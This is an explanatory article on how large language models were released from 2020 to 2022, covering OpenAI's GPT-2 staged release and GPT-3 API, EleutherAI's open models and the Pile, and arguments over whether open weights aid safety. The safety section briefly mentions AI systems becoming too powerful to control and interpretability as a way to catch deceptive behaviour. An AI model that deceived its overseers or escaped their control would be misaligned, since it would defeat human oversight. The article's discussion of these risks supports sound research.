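# Open replications and gated research releases of large language models, 2020–2022

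## How were large language models released before and after GPT-3?

GPT-3 is a large language model that OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, described in a research paper in May 2020. The following month OpenAI began selling access to it online, without giving customers the model itself. Over the next two years several other groups trained similar models and gave outsiders copies to run themselves. Two of these models were as large as GPT-3, and the rest were smaller. The groups were EleutherAI, a collective of volunteers who organised on Discord; Meta, the owner of Facebook; BigScience, a research collaboration of more than a thousand people; the Russian internet company Yandex; and Tsinghua University in Beijing. The groups set different terms. Anyone could download EleutherAI's models and use them for almost any purpose, while Meta gave its largest model only to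 researchers whose applications it approved.

### Weights, tokens and prompts

A language model estimates what comes next in a text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this to produce whole paragraphs.

The calculation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, the developer's software runs text through the model, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable. The parameters' final values are the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights and a fairly short program for running them can run and alter the model.

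Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that this process takes. For a dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token, a simple formula comes close:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, roughly two for the prediction and four for working out the corrections. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so training took about 3.15 × 10^23 operations. A machine that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,600 days. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, would have needed tens of days.

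The paper's main finding was that a model like GPT-3 could perform many tasks through few-shot prompting, without further training. Developers at the time usually fine-tuned a trained model for each task, which meant training it further on thousands of examples and changing its weights. Few-shot prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The user writes a few demonstrations into the text, such as English sentences each followed by a French translation, then adds an English sentence without one, and the model continues the pattern. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at once, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations on most tasks.

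On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. The previous record was 68.0%. Brown and colleagues attribute the gain from several demonstrations to the form of the task, since a model without demonstrations has no indication that the answer must be exactly one word. The gain depended heavily on model size, and the same demonstrations lowered the score of the smallest model in the study by almost 20%. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-3 with demonstrations scored 29.9%, below the 36.6% of a much smaller model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

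Few-shot prompting made it easier to sell access to GPT-3 without releasing the model, because a customer could adapt it to a new task just by sending text.

### What weights allow and an API does not

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send text to the developer's servers and receive the model's continuation. That is enough for many businesses, but a researcher who wants to know why a model produces a certain answer also needs to see the intermediate numbers in the calculation, change them and observe the effect. OpenAI (2024) told a US government agency that its own open-weight releases had helped academic research on the internals of models, and had let users run models on their own devices and modify them creatively.

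Privacy is another reason to want the weights. Fortune (2025) gives the example of a financial company that does not want its customers' data to leave its own infrastructure. Customers could modify a model through the 2020 API by training it further on their own examples, but only on OpenAI's machines and for uses that OpenAI accepted. The API could also change, since OpenAI (2020) advertised that it was "constantly upgrading" its technology. Upgrades suit someone building a product, but a scientist who wants to repeat last year's experiment needs a model that stays the same, as a downloaded one does.

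A downloaded model also stays with whoever downloaded it. OpenAI told the same agency that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its later models, and that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. Some people who are allowed to download a model cannot run it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 175-billion-parameter model fill 350 gigabytes. Nvidia's best processors of 2021 held 80 gigabytes each, so a user needed at least five.

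### GPT-2 and the staged release

Before 2019, researchers usually shared their trained language models. OpenAI departed from this practice on 14 February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the weights, training data and training code because it feared fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It published a paper and a version less than a tenth the size. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that some other researchers had the means to reproduce the work.

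In May 2019, OpenAI named its plan for GPT-2 "staged release". It would publish progressively larger versions and look for harm in the months between them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, describes those months as time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grew. The versions had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, though OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower figures for all three. The full model followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

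Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of public support. Near-identical wording had exposed a flood of fake comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules, but GPT-2 could write any number of different short comments at almost no cost.

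Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made the case for release in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He estimated that anyone could train an equivalent model for about $100,000. He argued that this cost would stop a small organisation but not a government that wanted to swing a foreign election, and that withholding the model would leave the people who had to detect and answer such a campaign without the tool they needed. He remained undecided, however, because release would also bring the misuse forward. Zelikman too accepted that states and large companies could build their own version, and he hoped the delay would give lawmakers time to respond. He and Howard disagreed about whether cheap access would do more for small-time abusers or for defenders.

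OpenAI's nine-month staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 produced some evidence about the risks of releasing the model, but not enough to settle the question. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two as a reason to release the full model. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but it admitted that it could not see every threat, and for most of the nine months the public had only the two smallest versions. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

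### GPT-3, the API and the Microsoft licence

GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues watched forums where people trade in disinformation, malware and fraud, and found few experiments with language models since GPT-2's release and no successful use. They judged the threat from such groups "not immediate". They were more concerned that people found it hard to tell GPT-3's news articles from those written by humans.

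OpenAI did not repeat the staged release. On 11 June 2020 it opened the API as a private beta for selected companies and researchers, and it reviewed each application built on GPT-3 before the public could use it. The company gave three reasons for offering an API and keeping the weights:

- Sales would help pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large and so expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used the weights, whereas an API would open them to small firms.
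- OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer, but could not take back a published model.

Size is the weakest explanation for why OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, because it withheld the small versions too. It had trained eight versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters, about the size of the first GPT-2 model it released. Commercial interest and control over misuse would each explain withholding all of them, but outsiders can't tell how much each mattered because both would lead to the same policy.

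On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020), which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. OpenAI (2020) did not use the word "exclusive" in its own announcement and stressed that existing customers would keep their access through the API. GeekWire reported that only Microsoft would have GPT-3's code and the underlying advances. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that "OpenAI should be renamed ClosedAI". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was less critical, saying that OpenAI had to earn money to compete with corporate laboratories. Years later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly agreed with the critics; Fortune quotes his view that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing.

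The API let OpenAI see how people misused GPT-3. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors, many with aims it had not expected to be common, such as spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. OpenAI had at first capped the length of outputs to hinder disinformation, but found that the caps made little difference to rule-breaking. This supports the argument for controlling access, but outsiders had to trust OpenAI's account, since the company was still only considering whether to publish statistics on incidents. By then it had ended the waiting list, and individuals in supported countries could sign up.

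### From a paper to a full release

Between keeping a model secret and giving everything away there are several intermediate choices. From most closed to most open, the main ones are these:

1. The developer publishes a paper and nothing else. DeepMind, Google's sister company, did this with its model Gopher, and outsiders could judge it only by the scores and samples that DeepMind chose to print.
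2. The developer offers an API, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.
3. The developer gives the weights to applicants it approves. This is gated access, and Meta chose it for OPT-175B.
4. Anyone can download the weights, under a licence that forbids certain uses. BigScience's BLOOM came with a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which also requires the same bans on any model derived from the original.
5. Anyone can download the weights under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. Yandex did this with YaLM-100B.
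6. The developer adds the training data, the code and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at points during training. EleutherAI went furthest in this direction. It published its training text, a collection of about 800 gigabytes called the Pile, as well as its code.

What outsiders can check about a model depends on whether they have its training data. Brown and colleagues tried to remove test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in. Retraining would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect of the remaining questions. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat that estimate without the training text.

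Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, uses a similar scale but leaves out licences, so BLOOM is classed as fully open, like EleutherAI's GPT-J, even though its licence forbids some uses. She questions how well the intermediate controls work, because an approved researcher can pass the files to a colleague and a developer can seldom see whether a stranger is breaking a licence, but she still considers gating a useful barrier. She also finds that restricted releases became more common after GPT-2, and that models below six billion parameters tended to be open while more powerful ones, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed.

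Of the seven releases in the table, GPT-Neo fits that tendency, with fewer than three billion parameters and weights open to anyone. The larger models are exceptions because their developers also released the weights, though Meta and Tsinghua gave them only to applicants. EleutherAI came first, and gave safety research as a main motive. It had kept the two GPT-Neo models on its hard drives for months as practice runs before releasing them, and was surprised by their popularity. VentureBeat reported that they carried the MIT licence. EleutherAI (2022) chose Apache 2.0 for GPT-NeoX-20B.

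| Model | Developer | Weights released | Parameters | Who could download the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI | 21 March 2021 | 1.3 and 2.7 billion | Anyone (MIT licence) |
| GPT-J | EleutherAI | June 2021 | 6 billion | Anyone (Apache 2.0) |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 9 February 2022 | 20 billion | Anyone (Apache 2.0) |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion | Researchers whom Meta approved, for non-commercial use |
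| YaLM-100B | Yandex | June 2022 | 100 billion | Anyone (Apache 2.0) |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion | Anyone, under a RAIL that forbids listed uses |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | August 2022 | 130 billion | Applicants who filled in a request form, for non-commercial research |

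## How did EleutherAI build GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B?

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. By February 2022 its volunteers had assembled their training text, the Pile, and trained four language models on it. They had no budget for hardware and relied on computing time donated by Google and CoreWeave, a small cloud company.

### Volunteers and donated computers

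The project began when Connor Leahy, who had earlier tried to replicate GPT-2, jokingly suggested on a machine learning Discord server that someone try GPT-3, and another member took the suggestion seriously. EleutherAI names Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders. They first called their new server LibreAI, then renamed it EleutherAI, from the Greek word for liberty. In a history of its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that the founders had not expected to get very far but had little else to do at the height of the pandemic.

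In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) write that the group's early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from fields other than machine learning. Laurence Golding, a web developer, followed a link from Reddit out of boredom and spent the next month collecting and processing data. Eric Hallahan, an undergraduate, helped with the early code and the website, and became one of the three lead authors of the GPT-NeoX-20B paper. The group had no formal membership, and anyone could join the server and read nearly all of its discussions. A member with an idea usually ran the first experiments alone, then recruited helpers and asked for a share of the group's computing time. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers lost interest or delivered their work late, and that outsiders could publish ideas from the server without giving credit.

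EleutherAI first used Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for machine learning, which Leahy could access through a programme now named the TPU Research Cloud. The team calculated that even with this generous allowance, training a model like GPT-3 would take more than two years, VentureBeat reported. Around the end of 2020 CoreWeave, an American cryptocurrency miner that also rented out graphics processors (GPUs), offered its own hardware free of charge. In return EleutherAI would publish the weights, try to produce a smaller version that was cheaper to run, and thank CoreWeave "very loudly".

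Clark (2021), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 253*, called it "quite mysterious" that Google was supplying computing power for copies of GPT-3 without really acknowledging it, and wondered whether the company wanted such models to spread. But Google may not have made any decision about language models in particular. According to VentureBeat's *GPT-3's free alternative GPT-Neo is something to be excited about* (2021), the Google programme providing the computing power supported research projects in general and expected them to share their results openly.

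### The Pile

OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training text, so EleutherAI had to assemble its own. *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset of 825 GiB (about 886 billion bytes) of mostly English text from 22 sources. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) sorts these sources into five groups. One pass through the Pile repeats the sources that its makers rated highly (Wikipedia appears three times), and the shares in the table allow for this repetition.

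| Group | Main sources | Size (GiB) | Share of training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic and professional writing | Medical papers, arXiv preprints, US court opinions, patents | 244 | 37% |
| Web text | Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia | 328 | 35% |
| Books | Books3, Project Gutenberg, BookCorpus2 | 118 | 15% |
| Code, mathematics and email | GitHub, DeepMind's mathematics problems, Enron emails | 104 | 9% |
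| Dialogue | Film subtitles, chat logs, European Parliament proceedings | 31 | 4% |

GPT-3's training text consisted of web pages, books and Wikipedia. The Pile has all of these, but nearly half of it is academic and professional writing, code and other specialised text. Gao and colleagues added code from GitHub because GPT-3 could already write plausible code without a dedicated code dataset, and they hoped a model trained on code would do better. They added mathematics problems because large language models were bad at them. Books3, the largest source of books, came from a copy of a private file-sharing site and later led to copyright disputes.

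Gao and colleagues wanted to know which of these sources GPT-3 could learn something new from, but could not afford to train a model of that size on the Pile. Instead, they used the API to measure GPT-3's prediction errors on each source. Because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others, they compared these errors with those of a much smaller model trained on the Pile. GPT-3 did relatively poorly on research papers, court opinions, patents and code. Gao and colleagues treat this as only a rough guide, since a larger model may improve more on some kinds of text than on others.

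For a more direct test, they trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models of identical design on 40-gigabyte samples of the Pile, raw Common Crawl and CC-100, a filtered version of Common Crawl. On LAMBADA, the last-word test, the Pile model scored 50.1%, the CC-100 model 49.7% and the raw Common Crawl model 43.8%. On held-out text from the Pile, the Pile model had the lowest error on all 22 sources. The gap was especially wide on code, where the Pile model needed 0.56 bits to encode each byte and the CC-100 model needed 1.65. This comparison favours the Pile model because it was trained on the same kinds of text. The LAMBADA scores are better evidence that the Pile's extra variety did not harm performance on ordinary English.

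### GPT-Neo

EleutherAI wrote its first training code for Google's TPUs using Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure library for splitting a model across many chips. Its volunteers found the library painful to work with but used it to train the two GPT-Neo models. By July 2021, people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

VentureBeat reported that the larger GPT-Neo model, with 2.7 billion parameters, beat Ada, the smallest GPT-3 model in OpenAI's API, on three tests of everyday reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the sizes of its API models, and outsiders at first assumed that Ada also had 2.7 billion parameters. Black and colleagues later put Ada at 350 million, and by that figure GPT-Neo was almost eight times as large.

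### GPT-J-6B

A worldwide shortage of GPUs delayed CoreWeave's hardware, so EleutherAI used its spare TPUs to train a larger model. Aran Komatsuzaki proposed the project and chose the design, and Ben Wang wrote the code. They replaced Mesh TensorFlow with a new library built on JAX, Google's software for fast numerical computing. The new code processed 151,000 tokens a second with a 6-billion-parameter model, while the old code processed 148,000 on the same chips with a model less than half that size.

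Komatsuzaki reported that training GPT-J took about five weeks and used 400 billion tokens, 100 billion more than GPT-3 was trained on. This required about 1.4 × 10^22 operations by the formula in the previous section, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's total. The design closely followed OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, with two changes to the layers, both of which EleutherAI kept for GPT-NeoX-20B.

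Komatsuzaki found that GPT-J performed about as well as the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 when tested without examples in the prompt, and that it came closer to its OpenAI counterpart than GPT-Neo had to its own. Later measurements by Black and colleagues support this. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, GPT-J scored 51.8% against 50.5% for Curie, the API model that outsiders believed to be the 6.7-billion version. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, GPT-J scored 17.0% against Curie's 19.6%.

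Komatsuzaki also published samples that showed the model's limits. Given the start of a list of facts about geese, GPT-J added that they are the biggest birds of prey and can fly 1,000 miles per hour. Its proof of a simple algebra theorem imitated the style of a textbook but made little sense.

GPT-J was also small enough for many people to run. InfoQ's *EleutherAI Open-Sources Six Billion Parameter GPT-3 Clone GPT-J* (2021) quotes Komatsuzaki's estimate that it needed just over 12 gigabytes of memory to run, though further training took much more. The project's code page, copied by Ecosyste.ms, offered a 9-gigabyte file for running the model, a 61-gigabyte file that included the data needed to continue training, and partly trained checkpoints.

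### The design of GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI's new GPU code, GPT-NeoX, could in principle train a model with 175 billion parameters, but the group settled for 20 billion because GPUs were scarce.

GPT-NeoX-20B is a transformer, the same kind of neural network as GPT-3. It represents each token as a list of 6,144 numbers and passes the lists through 44 layers. Each layer contains an attention part and a feed-forward network. Attention scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds information from those tokens to the current token's list, with more coming from tokens with higher scores. The feed-forward network processes each token's list separately.

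Attention needs information about word order because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens. GPT-3 has a separate list of learned numbers for each position in the text and adds it to the numbers that represent the token there. GPT-NeoX-20B uses rotary position embeddings, which Jianlin Su and colleagues published in 2021. Before attention compares two tokens, the program groups some of their numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point around the origin by an angle proportional to the token's position. If the angle is θ per position, the tenth token turns by 10θ and the seventh by 7θ. The rotations affect the comparison only through their difference, 3θ, which is the same for any two tokens three places apart. Different pairs turn at different speeds, so the model can represent both short and long distances. EleutherAI rotated only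 a quarter of the numbers, which gave the best balance of accuracy and speed in its early experiments.

The second change was to run attention and the feed-forward network in parallel. In GPT-3, the feed-forward network uses the output of attention. In GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, both start from the same input, and their outputs are added together. When the two parts run in sequence, processors that share a layer have to exchange partial results after each part. Running them in parallel lets the processors add their partial results first and exchange once, which made training 15% faster in GPT-J's code.

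The parallel design was also where the team made a mistake. Before each part, a step called layer normalisation (LN) rescales the numbers, using a few learned parameters of its own. The team meant both parts to share one such step, as they do in GPT-J:

output = x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₁(x))

The code gave each part its own:

output = x + Attention(LN₁(x)) + FeedForward(LN₂(x))

Black and colleagues noticed this when training was too far along to restart. They later trained small models both ways and found no difference in performance, but reported the mistake "in the interest of transparency".

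### Training GPT-NeoX-20B

CoreWeave supplied 96 Nvidia A100 GPUs, eight in each of twelve servers. Each GPU had 40 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, GPT-NeoX-20B's weights alone would fill that memory, and training needs much more. Black and colleagues therefore split each copy of the model across the eight GPUs in one server. The twelve servers processed different text at the same time and combined their corrections to the weights at every step.

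GPT-NeoX-20B trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or roughly 470 billion tokens, which took 1,830 hours (76 days). The same formula as before gives about 5.7 × 10^22 operations, four times as many as for GPT-J and less than a fifth as many as for GPT-3.

The team had the resources for only one full training run, so it could not test different settings at full size. It took most of its settings from the GPT-3 paper and chose a learning rate (the size of each correction to the model during training) between those of OpenAI's 13-billion and 175-billion-parameter models. Black and colleagues say the settings were almost certainly not the best for their model, since its design and data differed from GPT-3's.

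EleutherAI also trained GPT-NeoX-20B on some text more than once, because the Pile contains duplicates and the run continued into a second pass through it. Several other groups had reported that removing duplicates improves a model. Black and colleagues saw no sign of harm, as errors on held-out text kept falling after the second pass began, but they had not trained a model on a version without duplicates and did not rule out an effect.

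The team also built a new tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. It encodes a run of up to 24 spaces as a single token, so indented code takes up fewer tokens. Many of the design choices were meant to improve coding, but the team never measured the results because it had underestimated the difficulty and cost of the existing coding tests.

### Test results

Black and colleagues compared GPT-NeoX-20B with FairSeq 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model that Meta's researchers had released shortly before. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 of 32 evaluations and worse on four, with no clear difference on the other six. It had about 50% more parameters than FairSeq 13B, so some advantage was to be expected. The table gives selected scores without demonstrations and includes two GPT-3 models for comparison, whose sizes are outsiders' estimates.

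| Test | GPT-J (6B) | Curie (6.7B) | FairSeq (13B) | GPT-NeoX-20B | DaVinci (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 68.3% | 69.3% | 70.9% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| HellaSwag (most sensible ending) | 51.8% | 50.5% | 55.4% | 53.5% | 59.2% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 67.0% | 68.2% | 68.0% | 72.3% | 76.2% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 17.0% | 19.6% | 27.0% | 25.9% | 40.9% |

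GPT-NeoX-20B fell furthest behind FairSeq on HellaSwag, and Black and colleagues could not explain why. They first suspected that the Pile contained too much text that was not ordinary prose, but GPT-NeoX-20B did better than FairSeq on LAMBADA, a very similar task.

EleutherAI's models were much better at arithmetic than others of similar size. GPT-NeoX-20B got 68.0% of two-digit subtractions right, compared with 7.6% for Curie and 58.0% for DaVinci, though DaVinci was ahead on addition. The obvious explanation is the mathematics in the Pile, but Black and colleagues warn against concluding that the models had learned to calculate. Other researchers had found that GPT-J did best on the sums that appeared most often in the Pile. OpenAI and Meta had not released the training text needed to run the same check on GPT-3 and FairSeq. On a set of harder mathematics problems, no EleutherAI or OpenAI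 model reached 2% in any subject.

The model's knowledge of academic subjects was also weak. In its announcement, EleutherAI reported that the model averaged 29.0% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give 25%, compared with 26.8% for FairSeq 13B and 33.4% for DaVinci.

EleutherAI's models benefited more from few-shot prompting than FairSeq's did. With five demonstrations in the prompt, the average score rose by 6.0 percentage points for GPT-NeoX-20B and 5.3 for GPT-J, but by only 1.8 for FairSeq 13B and 0.5 for FairSeq 6.7B. Black and colleagues were unsure why, but suspected the training data that the two EleutherAI models shared.

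The averages combine very different results from individual tasks. Demonstrations raised GPT-NeoX-20B's TriviaQA score from 25.9% to 34.7%, but lowered its LAMBADA score from 72.0% to 69.8%. FairSeq 13B's LAMBADA score fell much further, from 70.9% to 51.8%. Part of the gap may therefore come from tasks where demonstrations lowered the FairSeq models' scores, rather than from any special ability of EleutherAI's models to use them. The paper's summary extends the claim to GPT-3 models of similar size, but the evidence is weaker because the team could not afford to run the five-demonstration tests on GPT-3 and relied partly on scores published by others.

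### What EleutherAI released

EleutherAI announced GPT-NeoX-20B on 2 February 2022 but held back the download for a week as a thank-you to its donors. On the day of the announcement, CoreWeave began offering customers online access to the model through a service called GooseAI (CoreWeave, 2022). CoreWeave had paid nothing and received no cash, but for that week the public could use the model only through GooseAI, which ran on CoreWeave's cloud.

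The full release included the weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence, and the code for training and testing. EleutherAI also published a checkpoint for every 1,000 steps of training, about 150 in all, so that researchers could study how the model's abilities developed. The finished model required two high-end gaming GPUs or one professional card to run. EleutherAI described the model as a research tool and advised against using it in products without careful consideration.

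EleutherAI wrote its own testing code, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs many standard tests on different models, including those available only through an API. Scores from separate papers are hard to compare because small changes in how a question is worded or marked can change the result. The harness applies the same procedure to every model and gives each test a version number, so later users can tell whether the procedure has changed. Phang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that many language-modelling groups already used it. EleutherAI, which became a non-profit institute in 2023, now calls it the standard tool for measuring open models.

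## Why did EleutherAI think that releasing its models would make AI safer?

EleutherAI gave safety as a main reason for publishing its models' weights, although OpenAI had cited safety as one of its reasons for withholding GPT-3's. Connor Leahy made EleutherAI's case in a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, and the GPT-NeoX-20B paper extended it the following year. The safety concerns included spam and fake news, but Leahy and several other members also feared that AI systems might one day become too powerful to control. They wanted to help alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend.

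Leahy's argument has five premises:

1. Some important safety research requires the weights of large models.
2. Models of GPT-3's size are not catastrophically dangerous.
3. OpenAI did most of the damage when it published the GPT-3 paper and showed that scaling up works.
4. Nobody can keep the technology from well-funded bad actors.
5. Keeping models secret does not protect public debate.

The need for weights supplies the benefit of a release. The rest of the list is there to show that the cost is small.

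### What safety researchers needed

Leahy took seriously the possibility that the first transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) would be a larger version of existing language models, with no radically new idea in its design. If so, researchers could learn about dangerous systems by experimenting on models like GPT-3 before anyone built such systems. He argued that GPT-2 was too small for this because some abilities worth studying, such as benefiting from few-shot prompting, appeared only in larger models.

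The other consideration was cost. In the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, a 2022 podcast interview, Leahy pointed out that training a large model is extremely expensive, while experiments on a finished one cost orders of magnitude less. By paying for training once, EleutherAI could open the research to people who could not have afforded to train a model themselves.

Black and colleagues hoped to see experiments in mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's internal calculations to work out how it performs a task, partly to catch deceptive behaviour before it does harm. They also suggested using a language model to score the behaviour of another AI system during training, since a model trained on human writing may have learned a useful representation of human values. Their other ideas were to make models write out their reasoning in steps, have them play characters who pursue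 a goal, and use them as assistants in alignment research.

Interpretability research requires a model's weights, and building a good scoring model usually means training it further. Much of the rest depends mainly on prompts, so researchers could have tried it through OpenAI's API. But the API cost money, and OpenAI kept the training text private. In her 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, Biderman added that companies regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested their models' limits.

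Gated access, which Meta chose for OPT-175B, is a more serious alternative because it would have kept the weights from most spammers. Whether it would have been enough depends on who does the useful research. Black and colleagues cite seven works that earlier public releases had made possible, including a 2020 forum post on GPT's internal calculations by a blogger who writes as "nostalgebraist". A pseudonymous blogger would struggle to get access if applicants had to give a university affiliation, but most academic groups would not, so gating would have preserved a good part of the benefit.

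Some people in the alignment community doubted that Leahy needed a larger model. They told him to use GPT-2 or name three experiments it could not support. He answered that he could name three, but that he had learned most from building large models and watching them closely without a fixed plan. This is a good reason to train a model but a weaker reason to publish one, since its builders learn these things whether or not they release it.

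### Were models of GPT-3's size dangerous?

Leahy argued that GPT-3 had existed for about a year and no malicious AI had taken over the world, so EleutherAI was "quite confident that models of this scale are not world-endingly dangerous". He thought it very unclear when larger models would become that dangerous, and he wanted the research done before then.

But OpenAI had controlled GPT-3 throughout that year, so the quiet year is limited evidence about what people will do with copies that nobody supervises. This hardly matters for the fear of a takeover, because the largest GPT-3 model got only 48% of three-digit subtractions right in tests by Black and colleagues and was unlikely to be able to outwit humanity. It matters a good deal for fraud and spam, which Leahy's premise does not cover. He told the Open Source Initiative that people might use the models for spam, or for something harmful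 that he had never thought of.

It is also hard to predict when harm will occur. Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2, wrote in a 2024 essay about that decision that someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of being right about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). OpenAI may have worried too early about GPT-2. By the same reasoning, even if GPT-3 is harmless, no one can infer from that which of its successors will be dangerous.

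### Had OpenAI already done the damage?

EleutherAI attributed more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3 to the publication of OpenAI's paper about it. Leahy compared this to the saying that the only secret of the atomic bomb was that it was possible. The paper showed that the design was simple. Researchers had also found scaling laws, regular patterns by which a model's prediction errors fall as it grows, so anyone with enough money could expect a larger model to work. According to Leahy, OpenAI expected to lead by about six months at best. He named six large models from other developers, including Microsoft's Turing-NLG, Google's Switch Transformer and China's Wudao 2.0.

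Leahy's figure of 99% expresses his confidence rather than a calculation. His list of rivals also doesn't fully fit his premise, because Nvidia and Microsoft had announced two of the six models, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, before the GPT-3 paper appeared. Large companies were evidently scaling up before OpenAI revealed any secret. That makes the paper less important than Leahy claimed, but it supports his conclusion that a release by EleutherAI would change little for such companies.

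Leahy also expected the most dangerous 1% of bad actors to cause more than 99% of the damage. If that 1% consists of governments and rich organisations that can train their own models, withholding a model from everyone else prevents less than 1% of the damage. The calculation fails if some of the most dangerous actors are poor, because they could download a model they could not afford to train.

Leahy answered that if "a bunch of random volunteers" with donated hardware could build such a model, almost anyone could. EleutherAI's own record suggests otherwise, since the volunteers had depended on two companies for hardware and even their largest model was far smaller than GPT-3. In his interview with the Open Source Initiative, Leahy estimated that in 2020 only a few dozen people really knew how to build these models, all of them at large corporations. He had a better example in the Russian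 government, which he said could simply buy a supercomputer.

The premise becomes stronger over time because training costs fall. Howard estimated in 2019 that training a copy of GPT-2 would cost about $100,000. By 2024, it cost around $20, according to Willison. Withholding a model therefore keeps it from small groups for some years. This delay is useful if lawmakers and online platforms use it to prepare, as Eric Zelikman had hoped they would with GPT-2.

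### Does secrecy protect public debate?

Leahy did not deny that language models could flood public debate with false or insincere text. He called them a "Photoshop for text" and noted that society had coped with image editing without banning Photoshop or restricting research on it. "Security through obscurity is not security," he wrote. He suspected that companies easily gained a reputation for safety by putting their models behind a paid API, while troll farms and social media algorithms that spread disinformation did more harm and got too little attention.

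The maxim about obscurity comes from computer security, where publishing a flaw lets the software's maker fix it, sometimes within days. No single party can fix public debate this way, since platforms would have to change how they check accounts and readers would have to change what they trust. The comparison with Photoshop is also loose, because a person has to work on each photograph, whereas a language model can write new comments without a person working on each one. OpenAI also reported that its controls had stopped hundreds of abusers, so they were not only for show.

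Leahy had a stronger argument when he said that restrictions leave the underlying weakness in place, and that researchers need models to study attacks and develop countermeasures. But progress was slow. In 2023, two years after GPT-J had given researchers an open model to work with, Biderman told the Senate forum that nobody knew how to detect AI-written text reliably. She partly blamed companies, because outsiders could not properly test the detectors they sold.

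### Who gains from a weaker model?

GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest dense model that anyone could download, but only the thirteenth largest in existence. Black and colleagues argued that releasing it would therefore help safety research more than the race for capability. The organisations pushing hardest for more capable AI already had better models and would learn little from this one, they reasoned, while ethics and alignment researchers would gain much more because few of them worked at the companies that had large models. The team accepted that the release might still speed up capability research to some degree.

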